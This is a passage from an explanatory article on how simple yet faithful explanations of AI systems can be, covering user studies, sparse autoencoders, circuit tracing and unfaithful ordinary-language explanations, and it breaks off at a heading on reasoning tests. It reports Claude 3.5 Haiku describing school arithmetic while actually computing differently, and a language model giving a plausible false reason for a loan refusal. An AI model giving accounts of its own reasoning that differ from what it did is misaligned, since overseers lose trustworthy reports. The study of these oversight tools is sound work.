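| One more defined concept | 5.9 s | 6.0 s |
| One more term in each rule's conclusion | 1.6 s | 2.4 s |
| One more rule | 1.0 s | 1.2 s |
| One more repetition of each condition | 0.9 s | 1.9 s |
| A "what if" question instead of a prediction (in the experiments on length) | 13.7 s | 21.0 s |

A defined concept is a name for a combination of conditions. For example, the guard program's rules could begin with "ALARM means that B to G are all yes". Of the four rule changes in the table, only adding defined concepts had a statistically clear effect in both settings. The "what if" questions also took clearly longer in both. Extra rules and longer conclusions had a clear effect in one setting, though the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which one. Repetition had no clear effect in either.

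Defining a concept usually shortens an explanation that uses it often enough. But participants answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out the conditions in full instead of referring to a name defined elsewhere. The shortest version of an explanation therefore may not be the easiest to read. The six seconds per concept may overstate how much time a definition adds in an ordinary document, because participants had to work through every concept to reach the answer, while they could skip rules that didn't apply.

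None of these changes to the rules had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and think this is why harder rules slowed people down instead. The type of question did affect accuracy. In the experiments on length, the odds of answering a "what if" question correctly were about a quarter of the odds for a prediction in the medical setting, and less than a fifth in the food setting. A safety assessor asks many "what if" questions, so a test that measures only prediction may overstate how useful an explanation is to her.

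The longest rule set had ten rules, so the figures may not apply to a list of several hundred. Extra seconds also matter more in some jobs than in others. In a clinical decision-support experiment in *Fool Me Once?* (2024), participants took 36.0 seconds per case with no explanation and 43.1 seconds with both a text and a visual explanation, about 20 percent longer. They did not spend measurably longer on cases where the explanation was wrong. This may be because they seldom noticed the errors, although people can also reject a bad explanation quickly.

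### Predicting a model and noticing its mistakes

A reader who can predict a model well may still be bad at noticing its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested both abilities in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a model. Some had a model that used two features of a flat and others had one that used eight. Some could see how the model calculated the price, while others saw only the result. Everyone saw the same flats and the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation. The two-feature model was

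$$\text{price}=\$350{,}000\times\text{bathrooms}+\$1{,}000\times\text{square feet}-\$260{,}000$$

In the first experiment, people who could see the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. By a rough calculation from the published test statistics, their average error was about 0.9 standard deviations below that of the other groups, a large effect. People who could see the eight-feature formula did worst. They had eight multiplications to follow instead of two, and one of the numbers was puzzling because the formula subtracted money for each extra room.

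The researchers then showed everyone an invented flat with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula gives

$$1{,}050{,}000+726{,}000-260{,}000=\$1{,}516{,}000$$

This price is far too high for a one-bedroom flat of that size, but the model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. Someone who noticed the problem would estimate a much lower price. The table shows how seeing a formula affected people's corrections. The effect sizes are again rough calculations from the published statistics.

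| Experiment | Effect of seeing a formula |
|---|---|
| 1. New York prices | Smaller corrections, by about 0.2 standard deviations |
| 2. Prices ten times lower | Smaller corrections, by about 0.3 |
| 3. Participants estimated every price before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4. No warning | Smaller corrections, by about 0.4 |
| 4. With a warning that the flat was unusual | No significant difference |

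Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the smaller corrections to information overload. People who were busy with the numbers in the formula may not have noticed the odd combination of rooms. The third and fourth experiments fit this account, because participants who had already studied the flat, or had read a warning about it, did about as well with a formula as without one.

Another possible cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen. In the first two experiments, participants guessed the model's prediction before giving their own estimate. Those who could see the formula guessed accurately, so they started from a price that was too high. The others apparently assumed, wrongly, that the model would allow for the strange layout, so they guessed lower and started closer to a sensible price. Anchoring on these guesses can't be the whole explanation,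 because the fourth experiment left out the guessing step and the difference remained.

Seeing a two-feature formula didn't make people follow the model more closely on ordinary flats, although they would have done better by accepting its predictions. In the first experiment, people who saw this formula said they were more confident in the model than people with the hidden eight-feature version, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but their estimates were just as far from its predictions. The difference in confidence did not reappear in the second experiment.

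These results do not show that assessors should avoid looking inside a model. The researchers designed the three-bathroom flat by reading the formula and seeing how much each bathroom added to the predicted price. Seeing the formula helped people looking for a weakness, but it hindered people trying to price one flat. The participants were also members of the public working with a single kind of model, and a trained assessor with more time might cope better.

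### Feeling informed

More detail can make people feel that they understand a system better without improving their predictions. In *Towards an Integrated Evaluation Framework for XAI*, Zhang, Hall and colleagues (2022) asked 57 psychology students at Cardiff University to work out which region a wine came from, using seven measurements such as its alcohol content. They told the students that an AI system did this almost perfectly. Three groups received decision trees that approximated the system, with one, two and three levels of questions respectively, and a fourth received no tree.

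Students with deeper trees rated their understanding and their trust in the system higher. Tree depth accounted for about 37 percent of the variation in rated understanding. But all three groups with a tree classified the wines about equally well, and much better than the group without one. Students with the deepest tree took roughly three times as long per decision as those with the shallowest.

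These ratings contradict the idea that every added detail reduces understanding, at least for trees of up to three levels, but they don't show that the deeper trees taught the students more. Zhang and colleagues think accuracy was close to its maximum in all three groups because the experiment emphasised accuracy over speed, so any benefit of a deeper tree may not have shown up in the scores. They also suggest that people may rate an explanation highly to justify the hard work they put into it. Students with one-level or two-level trees generally trusted the system less than students with no tree, so a very simple explanation may reduce trust.

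The total size of an explanation may matter less than the amount a person has to process for each decision. With a three-level tree, the reader answers at most three questions about a case, while the eight-feature formula requires using all eight numbers every time. This difference may explain why these results seem to conflict with the poor performance of people who saw the formula.

Zhang and colleagues expect performance to fall eventually as trees grow, but they did not test deeper ones. They also summarise eleven user studies from a programme run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, with about 12,700 participants in total. Most users liked explanations and found them useful, but information overload was common. Many of the tasks were so easy that explanations couldn't improve performance.

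Professional experience does not reliably prevent misplaced confidence. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed eleven data scientists using either SHAP or another popular explanation tool, then surveyed 197 more. Few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed, even with a tutorial. Some trusted a tool because it was publicly available and produced charts. In the observed sessions, most people missed four of the six data problems the researchers had planted. Participants leaned towards putting a model into use even after noticing something suspicious about it. They did so even when the researchers gave them nonsensical explanations, although more experienced data scientists were less likely to.

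Steyvers and colleagues found a similar result with language models in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025). They showed people a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, along with the model's explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more likely to be right. The explanations argued for the answers and did not describe how the model had produced them, so the experiment measured people's trust in the answers, not their understanding of the model.

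### Can a false explanation give understanding?

A simplified explanation that is wrong about some inputs is, strictly speaking, false. Some critics conclude that it can't provide real understanding. But scientists use false models all the time. The ideal gas law,

$$pV=nRT$$

relates the pressure *p*, volume *V* and temperature *T* of an amount *n* of gas, with *R* as a constant. It treats the molecules as points that do not attract one another. Real molecules take up space and do attract one another, yet the law is accurate for a thin gas, and a student who learns that halving the volume doubles the pressure has learned something about real gases.

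The philosopher Catherine Elgin argues in *True Enough* (2017) that such idealisations, or deliberate distortions, can be part of genuine understanding. She calls them "felicitous falsehoods". They draw attention to a feature that the model shares with the real thing, and their inaccuracies don't matter for the purpose at hand. Other philosophers reply that only the true parts of a model provide understanding. Michael Strevens, for example, holds that an idealisation indicates which factors make no difference. On his view, the gas law conveys the truth that the size of the molecules hardly affects the pressure of a thin gas.

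For explanations of AI systems, the two views lead to much the same test, which is whether the omitted detail matters to the question. "It depends on A" passes the test for an operator who wants to know how to start the machine on an ordinary day. It also draws attention to the fact that changing A reverses the answer for all 1,024 inputs. It fails for an assessor who asks whether the machine can start while A is no, because the omitted exception answers her question.

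In "Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI" (2022), Fleisher defends surrogates against the objection that they only rationalise a system's decisions, because they work in a completely different way from the system. He argues that idealised scientific models also misrepresent the things they describe, yet people gain real understanding from them. If he is right, working differently from the system doesn't disqualify a surrogate. But a particular surrogate may still misrepresent what matters. The decision tree that credited lung shadows for a network's diagnoses, when the network was detecting a watermark, would mislead anyone who asked what the network responds to.

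The comparison with science is weaker in another respect. Physicists chose the simplifications in the gas law and know roughly where it breaks down, for example when a gas is close to becoming a liquid. An explanation program introduces its distortions automatically, and its users may not know what they are. In a 2024 paper on separating idealisations from deceptive explanations, Sullivan agrees that falsehood alone is no reason to reject an explanation. She proposes evaluating whether a method's distortions can form part of a successful idealisation for a given purpose. She concludes that leading methods for producing feature weights and counterfactuals often fail this test, and suggests ways to improve them.

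Whether "It depends on A" passes Sullivan's test varies with its purpose. When a trainer teaches new operators the normal procedure, leaving out the exception is a useful first step, as in Knuth's remark about teaching. If a manufacturer offers the same sentence as evidence that the machine stays still whenever A is no, it omits the one fact that would refute the claim. This would deceive the assessor even if the manufacturer had used an automatic method and didn't know about the exception.

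Stating the error rate would avoid this. The explanation "It depends on A, except in 1.6 percent of input combinations, where the answer is reversed" is true, and an assessor who reads it knows that the machine might start while A is no.

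## Explaining the inner workings of neural networks

A surrogate can match a network's outputs on every test and still explain them incorrectly, like the decision tree that relied on lung shadows when the network was detecting a watermark. Mechanistic interpretability tries to avoid this mistake by describing the network's own computation. The trade-off between explanatory power and simplicity remains, but researchers can measure it more directly by counting the parts of a description and estimating how much of the computation it leaves out.

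When a network processes an input, each of its units, or neurons, produces a number called an activation. The activations change from one input to the next, while the weights stay the same. Activations are hard to interpret because neurons in language models typically respond to several unrelated things. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives superposition as one suspected cause, meaning that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so can't give each concept its own neuron.

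Researchers look for features, which are patterns of activation across many neurons that each correspond to a single concept, such as "Texas". A circuit is a set of features or neurons and the connections through which they produce some behaviour. An explanation of the behaviour is usually a diagram of the circuit with each part labelled.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that researchers train to split activations into features. It has a dictionary in which each feature *i* has a direction *d<sub>i</sub>*, a list of numbers showing how strongly the feature appears in each neuron. Given the activations *x* at some point in the network, the autoencoder assigns each feature a strength *z<sub>i</sub>*, which is zero for most of them, and adds up the directions to reconstruct *x*. Training makes the following loss as small as possible:

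$$\hat{x}=\sum_i z_i d_i,\qquad \text{loss}=\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error, which measures what remains unexplained. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets how much using a feature adds to the loss. LIME's formula combines disagreement and complexity in the same way.

Suppose an activation consists of four features with strengths 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, whose directions have length one and are at right angles. The autoencoder then minimizes the loss by lowering each strength by λ/2, stopping at zero. The remainder in the table is the squared error as a share of the activation's squared length.

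| λ | Strengths in the reconstruction | Features in use | Unexplained remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 2, 1, 0.5 | 4 | 0% |
| 1 | 3.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0 | 3 | 5% |
| 2 | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 15% |
| 4 | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 44% |

Part of the autoencoder's reconstruction error comes from features it drops, and part comes from underestimating how active the remaining features are. Researchers call the second problem shrinkage and have tried other penalties to reduce it. The autoencoder drops the weakest features first, though these may still matter. For example, a weak feature indicating that a user is asking for malware could determine whether a model refuses, even though leaving it out would add very little to the loss.

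A larger dictionary can reduce the reconstruction error without using more features per input. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained dictionaries of a related kind. Their largest dictionary for a small research model had 10 million features. On average, 88 were active for each token (a word or word fragment), and the reconstruction error was about 11.5 percent. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, they used 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and the error was 21.7 percent. A description of one token may therefore be short enough to read, although it depends on a dictionary too large for anyone to read.

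### Why description length may be a better measure than sparsity

If sparsity and reconstruction error were all that mattered, the best dictionary would have a separate entry for every possible text. Exactly one feature would then be active each time and the reconstruction would be perfect, but the dictionary would only be a list of everything the network had done. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, suggest counting the bits needed to send the activations to someone who already has the dictionary. This takes at most about

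$$L_0\,(B+\log_2 D)$$

bits, where *L*<sub>0</sub> is the number of active features, *B* is the number of bits for each strength, and *D* is the size of the dictionary. A larger dictionary costs more because it takes more bits to specify which features are active. Ayonrinde and colleagues applied this to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with 7 bits per strength.

| Description of GPT-2's activations for one token | Bits |
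|---|---|
| All 768 activations, without an autoencoder | 5,376 |
| 65 active features from a dictionary of 25,000 | 1,405 |
| One entry from a dictionary of every possible text of 128 tokens | 2,006 |

The paper gives 13,993 bits for the last row, apparently because it multiplies two terms that its formula adds. The autoencoder has the shortest description either way. But the comparison slightly favours the autoencoder, which reproduces only 93 percent of the variation in the activations, while the other two descriptions reproduce all of it.

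The figures also leave out the dictionary, which contains 25,000 × 768, or 19.2 million, numbers. At eight bits each, that is about 154 million bits. The autoencoder saves nearly 4,000 bits per token, so the total savings would equal the size of the dictionary after about 39,000 tokens. A computer could process that many quickly, but a person would also have to learn what the features mean.

Description length can also show when a dictionary is too finely divided. Suppose "French" and "legal text" each apply to 10 percent of texts. A dictionary could have these two features, or it could have separate features for French legal texts, other French texts and other legal texts. The three-feature dictionary is always sparser, because a French legal text activates one feature instead of two. If the two properties are independent, splitting lowers the average number of active features from 0.20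 to 0.19 but lengthens the description from 0.94 to 0.95 bits per text, so it isn't worthwhile. If 90 percent of French texts are legal, splitting shortens the description from 0.94 to 0.60 bits per text.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the idea on pictures of handwritten digits, comparing autoencoders with equal reconstruction error. The sparsest ones learned features that looked like whole digits from the dataset, and the least sparse learned small fragments. The autoencoder with the shortest description learned something like pen strokes, which can combine into many digits.

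Because a short description can still be unreadable, Ayonrinde and colleagues also require that people can understand each feature separately and add up what they have learned. Otherwise, a reader of the GPT-2 dictionary might have to consider more than 300 million pairs of features, as well as larger combinations.

### Circuit tracing

Features alone don't explain how a network gets from its input to its output. Ameisen and colleagues traced the connections between features in language models. These models have two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between token positions, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information at each position. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder, which uses sparse features to imitate what the MLPs do to their inputs. Its loss, like a sparse autoencoder's, combines reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty.

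A replacement model uses the transcoder in place of the original model's MLPs. For the small research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50 percent of the test texts. The researchers excluded easy cases by using only texts where the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence.

To study one prompt, researchers make the replacement model match the original exactly by copying the original's attention patterns, which determine where information moves, and adding back the difference between the two models' activations at every point. These differences appear as error nodes in the resulting diagram, called an attribution graph. Error nodes influence other nodes, but the graph doesn't explain where they come from, and nobody can interpret them. Adding the differences back guarantees that the graph has perfect fidelity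 on that prompt, and the error nodes indicate how much of the computation is still unexplained.

Lindsey and colleagues used the method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce the answer. A more direct path also links Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento".

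#### Pruning the graph

A full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so a program removes the nodes with the least influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues report the effect of this pruning for a prompt that asks for an acronym. Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features in the graph, and everything the program prunes counts as an error.

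| Nodes kept | Completeness | Unexplained remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 236 | 87% | 13% |
| 137 | 83% | 17% |
| 55 | 70% | 30% |
| 27 | 58% | 42% |

By this measure, the 27 most important nodes account for more than half of the computation. The next 28 add 12 percentage points, and going from 137 nodes to 236 adds only four.

Pruned graphs often still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so the researchers group similar features by hand and draw a much simpler diagram, like the one with Dallas and Texas. They deliberately didn't measure how complete these diagrams are, because the diagrams leave out parts that are necessary but uninteresting, such as features that recognise an arithmetic problem. As a result, nobody knows how much the version that most people read leaves unexplained.

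#### How often it works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Some failures occur because the graphs copy the attention patterns without explaining them. When Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose 1945 from three possible years for the end of the Second World War, the graph traced its answer to a feature that was active on the correct option, but didn't show how the model had recognised that option as correct. In another case, a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling and the model refused. Almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal.

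The graphs also normally show only active features, although an inactive feature can be the reason for an output. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which other features suppress when the model recognises a name. If the features for being unable to answer stay inactive when they should be active, the model may invent an answer, and the graph won't show those features unless someone includes them.

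The replacement may also work differently from the original even when their activations match. Ameisen and colleagues took pairs of features and compared the first feature's influence on the second, as predicted by a graph, with the effect of switching off the first feature in the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72. When they altered activations in both models, the effects were reasonably similar one layer later but diverged over further layers.

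Simplifying a graph can make it less faithful to the original model. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder can affect all later layers directly, so it can replace a chain of similar features. The average path from prompt to output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. But for a prompt about Copenhagen, the per-layer graph showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark repeatedly reinforcing each other, and the cross-layer graph hid this. If the original model also does this, the cross-layer graph is less faithful.

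Errors in the labels are harder to detect. In two-digit addition, the researchers could check a feature on all 10,000 possible problems, and they found many mistakes in labels they had based on examples of text. For example, they had labeled one feature as covering any sum ending in 5, including 7 + 8, when it covered only sums of numbers ending in 6 and 9. Researchers cannot check most concepts this way, including those involved in refusing harmful requests. Outside researchers can at least test the method, since Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made it available for models with public weights.

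### Training networks to have small circuits

Developers can also train a network so that it can be described simply. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI with small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained the transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero at every training step. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

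The researchers then chose 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to end a string of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still perform it while everything else was held at its average activation. The target was a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a typical probability of about 86 percent. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well. Disabling a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely impaired performance, so the network depended on it.

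The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double. An attention layer then copies this information to the end of the string.

Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues worked out that a very long list would dilute the signal, and the network did close long nested lists incorrectly. Ordinary networks of similar ability made the same mistake. The explanation therefore let the researchers predict behavior on inputs they hadn't yet tried, which a safety assessor often needs to do.

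Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary networks of comparable ability. In a network of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the network larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improved both, but the researchers struggled to keep networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They think such networks are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

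The small circuits also cover only the chosen tasks. The main components of the circuit for quotation marks have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues picked three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took about a day each. More complex behaviour in a more capable model might still require an enormous circuit. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later examined individual weights instead of circuits for chosen tasks, and found an interpretable role for a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights, far more than in ordinary networks.

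Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse network alongside an existing ordinary one, with extra layers that translate between their activations. They could change the ordinary network's output in the expected direction by changing a feature in the sparse network. They suggest doing this for a narrow set of important behaviours, such as deception, to provide evidence for a safety case, though their tests involved only punctuation in code.

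### Smoothing saliency maps

Researchers working with images face a similar choice between simplifying an explanation and changing the network. A basic saliency map shows the gradient, which is how fast the output would change if each pixel were slightly brighter. These maps tend to look grainy, so many methods smooth them. SmoothGrad, for example, adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their gradients.

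A function of one variable shows what can get lost. Suppose the output is

$$f(x)=x+0.1\sin(50x)$$

The output rises with *x* overall but has small, steep waves. Its gradient, 1 + 5 cos(50*x*), varies between −4 and 6. Averaging the gradient over random noise added to *x*, with a standard deviation of 0.1, removes the waves almost completely and leaves a gradient of 1. Someone relying on this number would expect a 0.01 increase in *x* to raise the output by 0.01, but where a wave is falling most steeply, the output would fall by about 0.04. The smoothed gradient describes the trend correctly, but a small change to the input can have the opposite effect.

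*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba et al., 2025) measures the trade-off between complexity and faithfulness in explanations of image classifiers. It measures complexity by expected frequency, which is higher for explanation maps with more fine-grained variation. The explanation gap is the difference between a method's expected frequency and that of the plain gradient. The paper compares networks that use ReLU, a common activation function with a sharp corner at zero, with networks that use a smoother function.

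| Method | ReLU: complexity | ReLU: gap | Smoother function: complexity | Smoother function: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |

Within one network, the trade-off in this table follows partly from how the gap is defined. Any reduction in complexity widens the gap by the same amount, whether or not the smoothing removed something important. A map that highlighted entirely the wrong region could also have a gap of zero if it were equally grainy.

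Comparing the networks is more informative. Changing the activation function roughly halved the complexity of the plain gradient, which has no gap because it involves no smoothing. Mehrpanah and colleagues conclude that the graininess reflects the network's own sensitivity to fine detail and isn't just noise in the method. Using a smoother activation function helps a developer who is still choosing a design, though smoother networks usually take longer to train. An assessor judging an existing ReLU network would learn little about it from a smoother network's maps.

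### Scoring an explanation as a whole

Completeness, circuit size and expected frequency each measure one aspect of an explanation. Several researchers have looked for a single test of whether an explanation is simple and still accounts for a network's behaviour.

#### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, judge an explanation by whether it helps prove something about the network. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest number in a short list. There are about 17 million possible lists of four numbers between 0 and 63. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how it works. Someone who knows that the network finds the largest number by comparing numbers in pairs may be able to write a much shorter proof, since there are only 4,096 pairs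 to check.

Shorter proofs usually guarantee less. Suppose researchers understand a mechanism that gives the right answer a 5-point lead over the next best, and three other parts of the network can each change this lead by up to 2 points. A short proof has to allow for all three reducing the lead at once, by 6 points in total, so it can't guarantee the right answer. In practice their effects may nearly always cancel out, but showing this requires either a longer proof or a better understanding of those parts.

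Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing proofs. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and explanations more faithful to the network gave tighter guarantees. They identified the accumulation of small, unstructured errors as a major obstacle. A large language model has far more of these errors than the networks they studied, and it is hard to specify exactly what a proof about its behaviour should guarantee.

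#### Surprise accounting

In 2024, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research organisation, described surprise accounting, a way to evaluate explanations of a neural network's behaviour without requiring a proof. It adds the surprise in the explanation to the surprise that remains in the network's behaviour once the explanation is known, both measured in bits. A lower total means a better explanation.

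The guard program gives a simple version of the calculation. Without an explanation, each of its 1,024 answers carries one bit of surprise, like a coin toss, for a total of 1,024 bits. Stating "It depends on A" takes 4.3 bits, enough to specify one of ten inputs and whether yes or no starts the machine. The 16 exceptions to this rule leave about 119 bits of surprise. Describing when the exceptions occur takes another 12.4 bits, enough to specify six of the other nine inputs and the value each must have. The table leaves out the few bits needed to specify the form of the explanation and its error rate.

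| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits left in the answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| "It depends on A" | 4 | 119 | 123 |
| The same, reversed when B to F are all yes | 16 | 119 | 135 |
| The same, reversed when B to G are all yes | 17 | 0 | 17 |

The incomplete exception in the third row scores worse than no exception, because it makes the explanation longer and still gets sixteen inputs wrong. The full exception uses 12 bits and saves 119.

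This calculation treats all inputs as equally important. If the answers came from factory use, where the exception occurs one time in a million, the longer explanation would remove very little surprise. "It depends on A" would then have the lower total, on average, until the record covered roughly 580,000 uses. An assessor worried about the machine starting unexpectedly would have to give those cases extra weight.

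#### Compositional description length

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, also use bits to score explanations, but they include the cost of making the parts understandable. They require an explanation to describe each part accurately enough to reconstruct what it does, within a tolerance that the user sets. Among explanations that meet this standard, they prefer the one with the smallest value of

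$$\underbrace{L(D)}_{\text{connections}}+\underbrace{\sum_f L(f)}_{\text{parts}}+\underbrace{L^{\text{int}}}_{\text{interpretation}}$$

The first two terms count the bits needed to describe how the parts connect and what each part computes. The third counts the bits needed to translate the parts into terms people understand. Gauderis and colleagues prove that the sum is never smaller than the length of the explanation's shortest description.

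Suppose describing one block of a network takes 5,000 bits. A researcher splits it into ten parts that take 200 bits each, plus 500 bits for the connections between them, which saves 2,500 bits. The split produces a simpler explanation only if interpreting the parts takes fewer than 2,500 bits more than interpreting the whole block. This is probably the case if the parts match familiar concepts, but it might not be if they are obscure mathematical operations.

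The effort needed to interpret an explanation depends on the reader and cannot be calculated directly. Gauderis and colleagues suggest using a code that gives shorter descriptions to structures people tend to find easy, such as sparse connections. Compression is then certain to improve the explanation, provided that a shorter description in the code always means a structure the reader finds easier. Experiments with people are needed to test this. In the experiments by Lage and colleagues, for example, defining a concept slowed readers down even where it could shorten the text.

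### When an explanation can fit anything

An explanation provides evidence about a network only if the method that produced it could have failed on a different network. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. A probe may succeed because the activations already encode the property or because the probe learned to compute it during training. Even a linear probe, which only calculates a weighted sum, can usually fit any yes/no labels, including random ones, for 769 examples if each has 768 activations, as in GPT-2.

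*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to check whether a probe is just memorising its task. Hewitt and Liang gave each word a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by memorising them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. A probe that scores 95 percent on grammar and 90 percent on random labels has a selectivity of 5 points, while one that scores 94 and 70 has a selectivity of 24. Hewitt and Liang found that more flexible probes did little better than linear ones on parts of speech but were much less selective. High selectivity doesn't prove that the network uses the information. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes as expected.

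*Causal Abstraction (2023)* proposes the theory of causal abstraction as a common language for mechanistic interpretability. A researcher suggests an algorithm and a map that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables, then tests whether changing a variable has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network. For example, if the algorithm has a variable for a US state, changing it from Texas to California should affect the answer in the same way as the corresponding change in the network. An algorithm that passes all such tests counts as a description of what the network does.

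Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this standard is empty if the map can be as complicated as the researcher likes, because any network then matches any algorithm under assumptions they consider reasonable. The proof assumes that different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no information about the input is lost. It also assumes that changing the activations at any layer can produce every output, and that the network already gives the same answers as the algorithm.

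For example, suppose a network imitates the guard program and each of the 1,024 inputs produces a different pattern of activations. One researcher claims that the network checks A first, and another claims that it first counts how many of B to G are yes. Each can build a map that pairs every pattern with the values their algorithm would have at that point. When a test changes one of those values, the map only has to select activations that lead to the right output. Both algorithms pass because the maps perform the computation that the researchers attribute to the network.

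Sutter and colleagues also showed this in practice. When they used flexible maps, language models with random weights perfectly matched an algorithm for identifying who receives something in a sentence, even though the models couldn't do the task.

Most researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear maps. Like sparse autoencoders, this approach assumes that networks represent concepts as directions in their activations. If a network stores something in a more complicated way, a linear map can miss it, and the assessor might wrongly conclude that it isn't there. Researchers could allow somewhat more flexible maps, but Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility is acceptable without an assumption about how networks store information.

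Another remedy is to count the map as part of the explanation. A map that lists 1,024 patterns is then no shorter than a table of the guard program's answers. The interpretation term in compositional description length counts the map this way, although the result still depends on the choice of encoding.

Researchers can also fit the map on some inputs and check it on others, a test that a memorised list would fail. They can repeat the procedure on a network with random weights, as a control like Hewitt and Liang's random labels. If the explanation fits the random network equally well, its fit to the trained network is not evidence of what that network learned.

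## Explanations in ordinary language

Explanations in ordinary language seem to avoid the trade-off between explanatory power and simplicity. They can state an exception, as "but if" does for the guard program, or mention the sepia tint that LIME cannot express using patches of an image. Almost anyone can understand them without learning to read a chart or circuit diagram, and a language model can write one about any decision in seconds.

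A language model can write a convincing explanation of a decision without any information about how the system reached it. Suppose a bank's system refuses an applicant because of her postcode, and a language model writes that her debts were too high. If she does have debts, the explanation is plausible, and she can't tell that it isn't faithful. Feature weights can mislead her too, but a program at least calculated them from the system's outputs.

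Researchers test the faithfulness of ordinary-language explanations differently depending on whether a model writes them after giving an answer, as reasoning before the answer, or about another model's activations.

### Reasons given after the answer

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found that it combined calculation with something like a lookup table, including a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. But when they asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the units, carrying the one, then adding the tens. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to show how far a model's account can differ from its computation.

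The school method gives the right sum, so a reader who checked the arithmetic would find nothing wrong. The account could still mislead someone looking for the model's weaknesses. They would test whether the model fails to carry, which would give 85, but might never test whether the rough estimate goes wrong.

Tracing a circuit takes a lot of work and often fails, so most tests use only inputs and outputs. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes two tests that also work for reasoning text. In one, researchers insert words that change the model's answer and check whether the explanation reflects them. The other, CC-SHAP, calculates how much each part of the input influenced the answer and how much it influenced the explanation. If the postcode strongly influenced the refusal but had almost no influence on the explanation, the explanation probably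 isn't faithful. Matching influence is weaker evidence that an explanation is faithful, because two explanations can depend on the same words and still describe different reasons.

Some people defend explanations that don't describe the model's computation. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that copies a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data but justifies it with textbook medicine. A doctor can use the justification to check the diagnosis. But the justification doesn't reveal the copying, which matters to an assessor who wants to know what the model will do with a patient unlike any in the training data.

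### Testing reasoning text with hints

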